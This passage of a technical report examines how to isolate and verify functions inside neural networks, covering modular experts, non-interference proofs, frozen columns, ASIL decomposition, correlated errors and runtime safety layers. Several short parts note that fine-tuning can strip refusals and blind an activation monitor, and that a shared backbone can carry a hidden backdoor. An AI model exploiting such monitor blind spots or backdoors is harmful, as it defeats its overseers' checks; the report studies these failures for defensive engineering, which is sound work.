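All the GRAM and NULLs results come from models trained only to predict text. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation, and their blog post lists instruction tuning (teaching the model to follow instructions) as an open problem. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to its production models. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to train a NULLs model further without losing the ability to remove documents.

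Instruction tuning can cause problems for a virology module whether the module is on or off. If it is on and the examples update the whole network, answers about viruses can teach the core the knowledge that was meant to stay in the module. If it is off, the model may not learn to use that knowledge when answering questions. A developer could also route the tuning examples by subject, but refusal has to cover every subject.

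## Can non-interference be built in or proved?

The GRAM results show how a module affects the rest of the model only on the texts the researchers tried. A guarantee covers every case of a stated kind, because it follows from the network's structure or from a proof about its weights. Such guarantees exist for some neural networks, but each covers a different kind of interference.

### Training data that cannot affect an output

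Goguen and Meseguer's condition compares a computer's outputs with and without one program's instructions. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, applied the same idea to training data. Their example is a company that trains a coding assistant on all its repositories, although each engineer is allowed to see only some of them. The assistant must not show an engineer code from a repository that the engineer cannot open.

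Let *D* be the training data, divided into domains such as repositories, and let *a* be the set of domains that a user may access. Let *M*_D(*a*, *x*) be the probabilities that a model trained on *D* gives to its possible outputs for a request *x*. The model satisfies non-interference for *a* if, for every request *x* and every two training sets *D* and *D*′ that agree on the domains in *a*,

*M*_D(*a*, *x*) = *M*_D′(*a*, *x*).

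In the camera network, *a* could contain only the pedestrian images. Someone could then mislabel every parking image, or replace them all with unrelated pictures, without changing the pedestrian output for any scene.

A developer could meet the condition by training a separate model for each set of permitted domains, but 50 domains have 2⁵⁰ such sets, about a thousand million million. Training one model for each access level can also leave each model with too little data, as Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2024), in *DOMBA*, point out. Tiwari and colleagues instead combine small experts when a request arrives. Their design has to meet three conditions:

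- Each domain trains its own separate weights, which form one expert.
- The gate, which chooses experts for a request, uses information only from permitted domains.
- The step that combines the chosen experts' outputs also uses information only from permitted domains.

An ordinary learned router breaks the second condition because it trains on all the domains. Suppose a user may access experts A and B, which give a certain word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A router trained alongside one version of a forbidden domain might weight them 80 to 20, for a combined probability of 0.82. With a different version of that domain, the router might weight them equally, for a probability of 0.70. The forbidden data has changed the output even though experts A and B are the same and the forbidden expert never runs.

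Tiwari and colleagues' simplest gate has no weights trained on the domains. A fixed language model turns the request into a list of numbers, and the gate compares it with a list for each permitted domain. The gate picks the experts with the closest lists, usually three, somewhat favoring those trained on more data. The system then weights each expert's output by how well that expert predicted the text so far.

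For systems with very many domains, a faster gate groups similar domains in advance and searches only the nearest group. Tiwari and colleagues present it as secure too, but it forms the groups from all the domains. Changing a forbidden domain could therefore move a permitted one into another group and alter which experts the gate considers, a problem the simpler gate avoids.

They tested the design on posts from 50 Reddit communities, treating each community as a domain. With every domain permitted, perplexity was 38 per cent lower than for the original pre-trained model. Fine-tuning a model on all the posts without separation lowered it by 48 per cent. With a single permitted domain, the average reduction was 11.5 per cent. On 79 code repositories, the reduction was between 44 and 62 per cent, depending on the programming language, compared with about 75 per cent without separation.

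The design made responses at most 1.9 per cent slower, but only because three experts ran at the same time on three graphics processors. Each processor also needed up to 13 per cent more memory. Merging the three experts' weights into one model, which would save hardware, reduced the improvement on the Reddit posts from 38 to 29 per cent.

Every expert in these tests is a small addition to the same pre-trained model, GPT-2 or OPT. If that model has a blind spot or a hidden backdoor, all the experts can inherit it. Non-interference does not rule this out, because the definition varies only the domain data and keeps the pre-training fixed. *PermDoRA* (2026) has a similar structure, with one adapter per domain on a frozen backbone and an access policy that determines which adapters to merge.

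A developer also cannot add the guarantee to a finished model by filtering what it retrieves. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) explains that every protected update must depend only on authorised data, and that the developer must also control all other shared state. A model that has already learned from excluded data does not meet these requirements.

Non-interference only rules out influence from domains outside *a*. If a request may use both the pedestrian and parking experts, a badly trained parking expert can make the combined output worse without violating the condition. The permitted set for a protected function must therefore exclude every function it needs protection from, which also prevents it from benefiting from anything it could have learned from them.

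Tiwari and colleagues suggest a weaker condition for future work, in which forbidden data may change the probability of any set of outputs by a factor between *e*^−ε and *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1, a probability could rise by up to about 10.5 per cent. Segal and colleagues' DOMBA also limits exposure to restricted data without ruling it out. Such limits may be enough for privacy, but a safety engineer would have to show that the permitted change cannot cause a dangerous decision.

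### Adding functions without changing old ones

Attempts to protect refusal by freezing weights failed partly because the frozen set was incomplete. Progressive networks avoid that problem by freezing an entire network and adding a new one beside it. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, call each network a column. Suppose the first column detects pedestrians and the second finds parking spaces. With *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ for their activations in layer *i*, and a separate set of weights *W*, *V* and *U* for each layer,

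*p*ᵢ = *f*(*W* *p*ᵢ₋₁)

*q*ᵢ = *f*(*V* *q*ᵢ₋₁ + *U* *p*ᵢ₋₁).

The parking column can use pedestrian features through *U*, but the first equation contains nothing from the parking column. The first pedestrian layer depends only on the shared image and the frozen weights *W*, and each later layer depends only on those weights and the layer before it. For any given image, the pedestrian output is therefore the same whatever the parking column contains, even random numbers. This prevents parking from interfering through weights or activations, both during training and while the network runs.

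The protection works in only one direction. If developers later retrain the pedestrian column, they change the features that parking relies on and have to test parking again. The protected function should therefore be trained first.

Rusu and colleagues tested the method on video games, scoring how quickly a network learned a new game against a score of 100 for a network with no earlier training. Two-column networks averaged 132 on Atari games and 209 on altered versions of Pong. Fine-tuning the whole network, which overwrites the old game, averaged 133 and 181. Freezing the old function therefore did not make the new one slower to learn.

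The drawback is that the network grows faster than the number of functions. If all columns are equally wide, a layer needs one weight matrix in the first column, two in the second and three in the third, so four functions need ten matrices instead of four. Rusu and colleagues slow this growth by compressing the connections between columns, but every new function still adds a column, and they found that the network used only a fraction of the added capacity. The old function also can't benefit from the new one. Even if learning to map roads would have improved pedestrian detection, the frozen detector stays the same.

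*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several functions into a network of fixed size. The method trains the network for one task, sets the smallest half or three-quarters of the weights in each layer to zero, and briefly retrains the rest to recover accuracy. It then freezes the retrained weights and trains the zeroed ones for the next task, which can also use the frozen weights. For each task, the system stores a mask that lists the weights to use. Applying the first task's mask restores the network exactly as it was before later tasks were added. The method also freezes the biases and normalisation constants, since changing them could alter the outputs for earlier tasks.

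Freeing weights for new tasks made a network less accurate on its first task. Mallya and Lazebnik started with a network that sorted images into 1,000 classes with an error rate of 28.4 per cent. The rate rose to 29.3 per cent when they freed half the weights, or 30.9 per cent when they freed three-quarters. It did not change after that, however many tasks they added. A network trained jointly on the same images and a large collection of scenes had an error rate of 33.5 per cent on the first task.

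Later tasks get fewer weights. The first task kept 67 million of about 134 million, the second about 17 million and the third about 13 million. The error rate for recognising car models was 16.0 per cent when that task was added first, 18.3 per cent when it was added second and 19.9 per cent when it was added third. The packed network for four tasks took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks.

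PackNet cannot run all its tasks at once. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, both equal to 1, with a frozen pedestrian weight of 2 and a newer parking weight of −3. Its activation is ReLU(2) = 2 under the pedestrian mask and ReLU(2 − 3) = 0 under the parking mask. The neuron cannot hold both values, so a car would have to process each image twice, losing the computing time that sharing a network was meant to save. The guarantee also depends on the software that applies the masks, which must be trusted like the kernel of a partitioned computer.

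Mallya and Lazebnik also tried assigning whole filters (groups of weights that each produce one feature) to each task. Old filters take no input from new ones, as in a progressive network, so every task can run in a single pass. But they could free only about 30 per cent of the filters, nearly all in the last layers, and had room for only one extra task. When that task was recognising bird species, the error rate was 35.7 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent when they freed individual weights and 36.8 per cent when they trained only a new output layer.

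### Bounding the effect of an unrelated signal

For a network that is already trained, engineers can try to prove a limit on how far one part can affect another. Let *f*_S(*x*, *u*) be the protected output, where *x* is the information it should use and *u* is anything else, such as an unrelated input or another module's activations. The property is

|*f*_S(*x*, *u*) − *f*_S(*x*, *u*′)| ≤ ε

for every *x* and every two values *u* and *u*′ within stated ranges. If ε is zero, *u* has no effect at all.

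A small network shows how to calculate ε. Let *x* be a pedestrian signal and *u* a parking signal, both between 0 and 1. The first layer computes *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*u*), and the second computes a pedestrian score of 2*h*₁ and a parking score of 3*h*₂. The weight matrices are block-diagonal, so each function's signals feed only that function. Changing *u* leaves the pedestrian score the same, so ε = 0.

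Now add one cross weight of 0.1 from the parking signal to the pedestrian neuron:

*f*_S(*x*, *u*) = 2 · ReLU(*x* + 0.1*u*).

Changing *u* by at most 1 changes the neuron's input by at most 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, and the last weight doubles it, so

ε = 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2.

If the car brakes when the score is above 1.5, the parking signal cannot change the decision for any scene whose score is more than 0.2 from that threshold.

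The product 2 × 0.1 is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. It is easy to compute but can be far larger than the actual effect. Suppose the network adds a neuron *h*₃ = ReLU(0.1*u*) and subtracts 2*h*₃ from the pedestrian score. For the allowed signals, the score is 2(*x* + 0.1*u*) − 0.2*u* = 2*x*, so parking has no effect. Multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path and adding the results still gives a bound of 0.4, because this method ignores the signs that make the paths cancel. These overestimates multiply with depth, so if each of 20 layers doubles the overestimate, the final bound is about a million times too large.

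Interval bounds instead track the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. If *x* is fixed at 0.5 in the network with one cross weight, the pedestrian neuron lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and the score between 1.0 and 1.2, a width of 0.2 again. But if *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the score lies between 0 and 2.2. Most of that range comes from the pedestrian signal itself, so the range shows little about parking's effect.

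A verifier can separate the two effects by analysing two copies of the network with the same *x* but different *u*. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) calls this self-composition and notes that information-flow properties generally compare two runs. In the example, the copies differ by at most 0.1 at the pedestrian neuron and 0.2 at the output, whatever the value of *x*.

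In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carry such bounds on differences through the network one layer at a time. If the final bound is too loose, they split the problem into cases where a neuron's difference is positive or negative, to bound each case more tightly. The method can raise false alarms. They tested it on 817 problems, including some on small image classifiers and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They describe such two-run verification as much underexplored.

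The bound holds only within the stated range of *u*. If a faulty parking module sends 50 instead of 1, the pedestrian score can change by 10. Engineers can prevent this by clipping the module's output to the range from 0 to 1 before it reaches the detector. The proof then covers any parking module, just as the seL4 proof holds whatever the other partition contains. Few trained networks have such a narrow connection between functions, so engineers would have to build it in.

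Even exact non-interference is hard to check. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding it is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. If someone finds a violation, anyone can confirm it quickly, but no known method can quickly rule out violations for every network. Checking whether an updated network computes exactly the same function as the old one is also co-NP-complete. Wurm also shows that verification generally becomes harder when the weights can vary as well as the inputs, because unknown weights multiply unknown activations. This is another reason to bound what a module can send instead of verifying it for every set of weights it might have.

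### Certifying that a decision ignores an input

The closest existing proofs come from fairness research on whether a person's age or sex can change a decision. Here, *u* is the sensitive attribute and *x* is everything else about the person. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) look for proofs that cover every possible applicant, including those not in any data set.

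The paper's example is a credit network whose inputs are an amount, scaled from 0 to 1, and an age. The analysis works backwards from each decision to find the combinations of amount and age that lead to approval and those that lead to refusal. It then removes age from both sets. If some amount appears in both, two people who ask for the same credit can get different answers because of their ages.

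Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so a full analysis of the example's four hidden neurons would have to consider 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and 100 neurons would have 2¹⁰⁰. Urban and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the inputs into regions where most neurons stay on or off, and skipping regions that would take too long. In the example, they prove that age has no effect for amounts up to 0.5, find that it has an effect for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, and leave amounts above 0.75 undecided. An engineer could rely on the certified region alone, but an image has thousands of inputs to divide instead of one.

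Later tools have made progress on small problems. *FairQuant* (2024) reports that an earlier tool, Fairify, could certify only networks with up to 100 neurons. It also explains that ordinary robustness verifiers are a poor fit because they start from one known input, while this property concerns every pair. *NNV3* (2026) checks one person at a time. On census data, it proved that changing only the sensitive attribute leaves the decision the same for 87 to 89 per cent of samples, taking under 0.8 seconds for each. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes a similar check, which tests whether fixing some inputs keeps the label the same whatever values the others take. This check is also NP-hard in general.

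*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from classifiers that provably ignore the sensitive attribute for every possible input, although these starting classifiers are less accurate than trained models. By comparison, changing the attribute left the decisions of ordinarily trained classifiers unchanged in 96.8 per cent of test cases on one data set and only 25.6 per cent on another.

These certificates cover the final decision, not the score behind it. A parking signal could push a pedestrian score almost to the threshold without changing the decision, and a small disturbance from elsewhere could then push the score across. An ε bound on changes to the score would reveal the lost margin.

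### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes standard file formats and equal-cost hardware, which the organisers kept for 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results for four kinds of network.

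| Network | Parameters | What the proof must cover | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers describing the aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Classifiers for short texts | 4,000 | A region of 30 numbers around each sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A change of 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

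Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but it has a simpler structure, and its problems concern small changes to particular images. A bound on cross-influence has to hold for every scene and every state of the other module. The collision-avoidance problems come closer to that requirement, but they have only five inputs.

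The transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so this set had little chance of exposing a wrong proof. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets. Verifiers are software and can have bugs too, and Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for these tools.

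For language, the competition covers only classifiers that sort sentences after a larger model has turned them into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that larger model. The 5-billion-parameter version of GRAM is about 65,000 times the size of the largest vision transformer in the table.

These limits may change quickly. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Unlike the old one, the competition's new specification format can describe properties that involve several networks, so organisers can include more comparisons between models. But the largest network in 2026, VGG-16, has been in the competition since 2022.

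### Choosing a guarantee for the hazard

Each guarantee can hold while the others fail. Suppose a company trains a pedestrian detector jointly with a parking function, freezes it and adds a new column for reading road signs. The new column cannot change the detector's output, but mislabelled parking images may already have damaged the detector. If the company instead trains the detector only on pedestrian images, bad parking data cannot affect it, but a parking sign in the scene can still confuse it, because non-interference over training data covers changes to the training set, not to the input. A proved bound of 0.2 would limit the effect of a parking signal on the current network, but a single training step on the shared weights could invalidate the proof.

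The choice therefore depends on what the engineer expects to go wrong. Separate training data protects against a careless or malicious data supplier, frozen weights protect against later updates, and a proved bound protects against misbehaviour while the car is driving. A car exposed to all three hazards needs a combination, such as a detector that is trained on its own data, has frozen weights, and accepts only clipped signals from other modules.

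Even the combination would not show that the detector works. A detector that always reports an empty road is unaffected by parking data, new columns and parking signals, so it passes every isolation test. Freezing also preserves any mistake the detector already makes, such as missing pedestrians in snow.

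## Can two parts of one network count as independent channels?

Even a perfectly isolated detector can miss a pedestrian. When engineers cannot make one element reliable enough, they often add another that can meet the same requirement alone, and call each one a channel. In the camera network, another pedestrian head on the same backbone would add a channel with little extra computing time, as would a small monitor that reads the backbone's activations and raises an alarm when they look wrong. But a second channel helps only if it works on images where the first fails. The channels must therefore be independent, which rules out common-cause failures as well as cascading ones.

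### How ASIL decomposition works

Under ISO 26262, a requirement normally takes the highest ASIL of the goals it serves, a rule Schildbach describes as ASIL inheritance. If emergency braking is ASIL D, so is every element between the camera and the brakes whose failure could prevent it.

The ISO standard allows engineers to lower those grades through decomposition. They replace one requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would satisfy the original on its own, and assign them to sufficiently independent elements. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) suggests this when a complex element cannot meet a high grade, would be too expensive to bring up to that grade, or was not developed under the standard. Most neural networks fit at least one of these descriptions. The table shows the permitted splits.

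| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D) or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C) or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in front of the bracket is the grade to which engineers develop the element, and the letter inside is the grade of the original requirement. B(D) therefore means ASIL B work on half of an ASIL D requirement. The bracket stays when engineers split an element again, so C(D) can become B(D) + A(D) in the table published by No Magic, a maker of modelling software. The bracket is a reminder that some obligations keep the original grade. In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011), for example, the targets for hardware failures stay at ASIL D after a split.

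Favaro and Piovesan describe an electric motor that must not start by mistake while the car is moving fast. Software on the main processor decides when to run the motor, so it begins at ASIL D. The engineers add a small logic chip that measures the car's speed and disables the motor above a threshold. The chip has its own clock and power supply, runs no software and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. It becomes the D(D) element, and the complicated software drops to QM(D). A B(D) + B(D) split would have needed two full processors with differently designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive.

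Before adding the chip can lower any grade, the engineers must show that the two elements are independent, through a dependent-failure analysis that looks for anything that could make both fail. If both elements were programs on one processor, Favaro and Piovesan would ask whether they share an operating system, firmware, memory or arithmetic unit. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) explains that both requirements keep the original grade if the analysis doesn't show independence.

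Engineers have often misapplied the scheme. In *ASIL Decomposition* (D'Ambrosio and Debouk, 2013), two participants in the standard's development report that not all uses in industry fit its intent. The method addresses systematic failures, which come from design mistakes, and was not meant to lower the grade of hardware that fails at random. D'Ambrosio and Debouk also describe "modified" ASIL algebra, which they attribute partly to designers building systems from the bottom up. This mistake is easy to make because the splits look like addition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, every row of the table adds up. A designer might buy two copies of an ASIL B camera module and declare the pair ASIL D, but both copies contain the same design mistakes, so they fail in the same situation.

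A neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer for the same image, so a second copy misses every pedestrian that the first one misses. ISO 26262 may not count such a miss as a malfunction, because its scope excludes a system's nominal performance and the network is computing exactly what its weights specify. Sari and Reuss therefore propose extending the dependent-failure analysis to cover the limitations of the technology.

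### How shared causes change the arithmetic

Two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will both fail on the same demand once in a million.

Now suppose a fraction *β* of each channel's failures comes from causes that defeat both. With *p* for the failure probability of each channel, the probability of losing both is approximately

*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, *P* = 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

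| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |
| 50% | 2,000 demands |
| 90% | 1,100 demands |

With a 90 per cent share, the second channel has achieved almost nothing, because one channel alone fails once in 1,000 demands.

The ASIL letters do not supply the numbers for this calculation. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard sets an acceptable level of risk only implicitly, and mapping ASILs to failure probabilities would require assumptions that the industry has not yet agreed on. An engineer who writes B(D) + B(D) claims that the two channels are independent but does not specify the degree of independence.

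### Two heads on one backbone

Suppose a developer gives the camera network two pedestrian heads with separate weights and proposes to grade each ASIL B(D). If the backbone encodes a pedestrian in snow as an empty pavement, both heads receive the same faulty activations. The backbone can violate the original requirement on its own, so it needs ASIL D. The heads are not sufficiently independent, so they also keep ASIL D.

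Separate head weights remove some failures, such as a badly trained output layer in one head. How much this helps depends on where the misses come from. If nine in ten begin in the backbone, *β* is at least 0.9 (the last row of the table above).

The heads share more than the backbone. The next table compares the heads with an activation monitor and with two networks trained separately for the same camera.

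| Possible shared cause | Two heads | Model and activation monitor | Two separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt or glare on the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps in the training images | Yes | Usually | Unless the collections differ |
| Mistakes in the labelling rules | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Backbone weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| A faulty training run | Yes | Yes, if it damaged the backbone | No |
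| A hazard nobody thought of | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Labelling rules are an easily overlooked source of shared errors. If annotators follow a rule to ignore people who are more than half hidden, every head trained on their labels will learn to ignore those people too. If the test set was labelled under the same rule, these misses will be scored as correct.

### A monitor inside the model it checks

Activation monitors are attractive because a model may represent something that its output does not show. After the fine-tuning described earlier, a probe could still recognise harmful requests that the model no longer refused, so a monitor could have blocked those answers. TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety-related systems, lists neuron activations among the signals a monitor can use. In the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, if the monitor itself uses AI, the justification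 must also cover its independence from the primary system.

A short argument shows where this independence ends. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations that the backbone computes from image *x*, and let *m* be any monitor that reads only those activations. If an image with a pedestrian, *x*₁, and one without, *x*₂, produce the same activations, then

*m*(*h*(*x*₁)) = *m*(*h*(*x*₂)).

If two inputs produce the same activations at the point where the monitor reads, the monitor gives the same output for both, however well it was trained. It can catch mistakes that arise after that point, but it cannot recover information lost earlier. Activations in real networks are seldom exactly equal, but a small difference helps only if the monitor learned to detect it in training.

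The network's confidence has a similar weakness as a warning signal. TR 5469 cautions that classifiers often give wrong outputs with high confidence. A single training run could also be a common cause of failure, disabling both refusals and the monitor meant to detect their loss. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning that removed refusals also shifted the activations so far that a probe with its old threshold often worked little better than chance.

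*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of the same problem in aviation, where a monitor receives inputs already processed by the learned function it watches. This design avoids duplicate work, but the monitor and the processing then need the same level of assurance. Engineers must either raise the learned function to the monitor's level or accept a lower level for the monitor. The same choice applies to an activation monitor, because the backbone it watches also produces its inputs.

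### Do separately trained networks fail separately?

The obvious remedy is to train two complete networks that share nothing. Software engineers tried the equivalent decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer chooses an output by vote.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program without consulting one another, and the researchers ran every version on a million random test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But the programmers had tended to go wrong on the same difficult cases. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of these. This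 was far more than independence would produce, and a statistical test rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence.

TR 5469 nevertheless recommends the approach for neural networks, on the grounds that independently trained models are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. Measurements contradict this claim. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation *ρ* between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two networks fail on exactly the same images.

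| Pair of networks | Handwritten letters | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, design and type of starting weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Different data, same design and type of starting weights | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Everything different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing a network's design or how its starting weights were chosen made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. Only training the networks on separate data lowered it noticeably, and it still stayed far from zero. On the letters, each network was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, two networks would both be wrong on about 1.1 per cent of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5 per cent.

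The correlation was also higher when the networks were more confident. Among the eighth of images on which they were least certain, it fell to 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs when everything differed. Among the most confident eighth, it was at least 0.99. When one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too, so neither their agreement nor their confidence would have revealed the error.

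Gottschalk and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty for sharing errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a rough imitation of different sensors, worked better but still fell well short of independence. These are preliminary results on tiny images, and a camera and a radar differ much more than two views of one digit.

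Large language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a question usually has one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest. But comparing two models' answers can't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. If both are wrong on 5 questions in 100 and agree on 3 of them, the comparison reveals only the other 2.

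Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed, so pairing better models may help less. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and found that a grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. A language model that checks another model's answers for safety could miss shared errors in the same way.

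Redundancy can still help. The two letter classifiers were wrong together less often than either was wrong individually. But the channels' failure rates can't simply be multiplied, and measuring the correlation well enough to estimate the joint failure rate takes a great deal of data. Suppose a developer wants to show that two channels fail together less than once in a million images. If the channels were known to be independent, each would need to fail less than once in 1,000 images, and about 3,700 test images per channel without a failure would support that at 95 per cent confidence for the pair. To justify multiplying, however, the developer must show that the correlation is below about 0.001. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, this takes roughly 2.7 million images, nearly as many as the 3 million or so needed to test the complete system directly.

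TR 5469 suggests that developers could use verification and simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulated images are cheaper to produce, but the calculation applies to them too. The simulator also adds a common cause if it omits a situation in which both networks fail.

Proposals to decompose requirements across learned components usually require more than training the components separately. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) calls for at least three differently designed components on sufficiently independent elements, and warns that each may still need safety measures at the original grade. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that checks the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems while the vehicle is in use. TR 5469 lists many kinds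 of diversity, including different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. It also lists diversity of technology, which allows a channel that is not a neural network.

### Why a simple second channel supports a stronger claim

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a way to multiply the two channels' probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. They pair a complex channel A with a channel B that is simple enough that it may have no faults. An engineer estimates *p*_A, the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B, the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand.

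If B is perfect, the system is safe whatever A does. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A fails. Both channels then fail together with a probability of at most

*P* ≤ *p*_A · *p*_B.

The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect is fixed before any demand arrives. A snowy scene may make A more likely to fail, but it cannot introduce a fault into B. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers put the chance of any fault in B at 1 in 100, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

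If B is instead a second neural network, *p*_B is practically 1, because nobody would seriously claim that a network with millions of weights might never misjudge an image. The bound then reduces to *p*_A, so adding the second network doesn't improve it. To claim any benefit from the second network, the engineer has to go back to measuring the correlation.

Even if B is simple, the engineer's two estimates may both be wrong for the same reason, for example because both channels implement a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby account for this dependence by adding the probability of such a shared mistake to the bound. If that probability is also 1 in 100,000, the bound doubles to about 1 in 50,000. Proofs, thorough reviews and exhaustive tests can all support the estimate for B, but each is realistic only if B is small.

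The D(D) + QM(D) split suits neural networks better than B(D) + B(D) because the network can be developed at QM, however complex it is, provided a simple ASIL D element can meet the safety requirement without it.

### Checkers and fallbacks outside the network

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes several designs of this kind. Developers can add a backup built without AI, which can be as simple as switching off the power, and a detector that triggers it. They can also put a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, around the network's output. The simplest cage is a pair of limits, which would stop a network that controls speed from commanding more than the permitted maximum. Fixed limits do not suit a moving car, because it cannot stop the moment it reaches a boundary. Engineers can instead use control theory to calculate a set of states from which the car can always remain safe, and have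 the supervisor intervene before the car leaves that set. If the limits are too tight, the network ends up imitating the limiter instead of using its own abilities.

The best-known version is Simplex, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems. A high-performance controller that nobody can verify runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over when a monitor detects that the machine is approaching an unsafe state. Aviation engineers call the general pattern runtime assurance. Ordinary partitioning works well here because the checker is a separate program, so the kernel can prevent the network from accessing the checker's memory or using its processor time.

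Fenn and colleagues describe how the grades work in aircraft, where assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E. Conventional practice might assign level A to the monitor and the backup and level C to the complex function. They list three conditions for doing the same with a neural network:

- The network must itself reach at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure of the network in all operating conditions.
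- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think partitioning can meet the last condition but are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two. No accepted method exists for demonstrating a network's level of assurance, and a simple monitor may not recognise a plausible but wrong answer. A developer can also claim the reduction from A to C only once in a design, so adding a second monitor does not allow a further reduction.

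Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a version of the pattern for perception. A learned driver handles the whole task, and a separate safety layer uses laser measurements from a lidar to check for obstacles. Its algorithm groups nearby laser points by geometry and contains no learned weights. An analysis of the sensor and algorithm proves that it detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies

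*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. Take *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres as an example. The layer is then certain to see an obstacle 0.5 metres tall from 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 72 kilometres an hour, ignoring reaction time. For an obstacle 0.3 metres tall, the certain distance falls to 20 metres and the safe speed to 51 kilometres an hour. If the learned driver misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

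### When the safety layer uses the network's output

The geometric checker does not detect lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely beside the road. The learned driver does detect them, but safety engineers normally don't let a verified layer rely on an unverified output. Bansal and colleagues ask when that rule can be relaxed.

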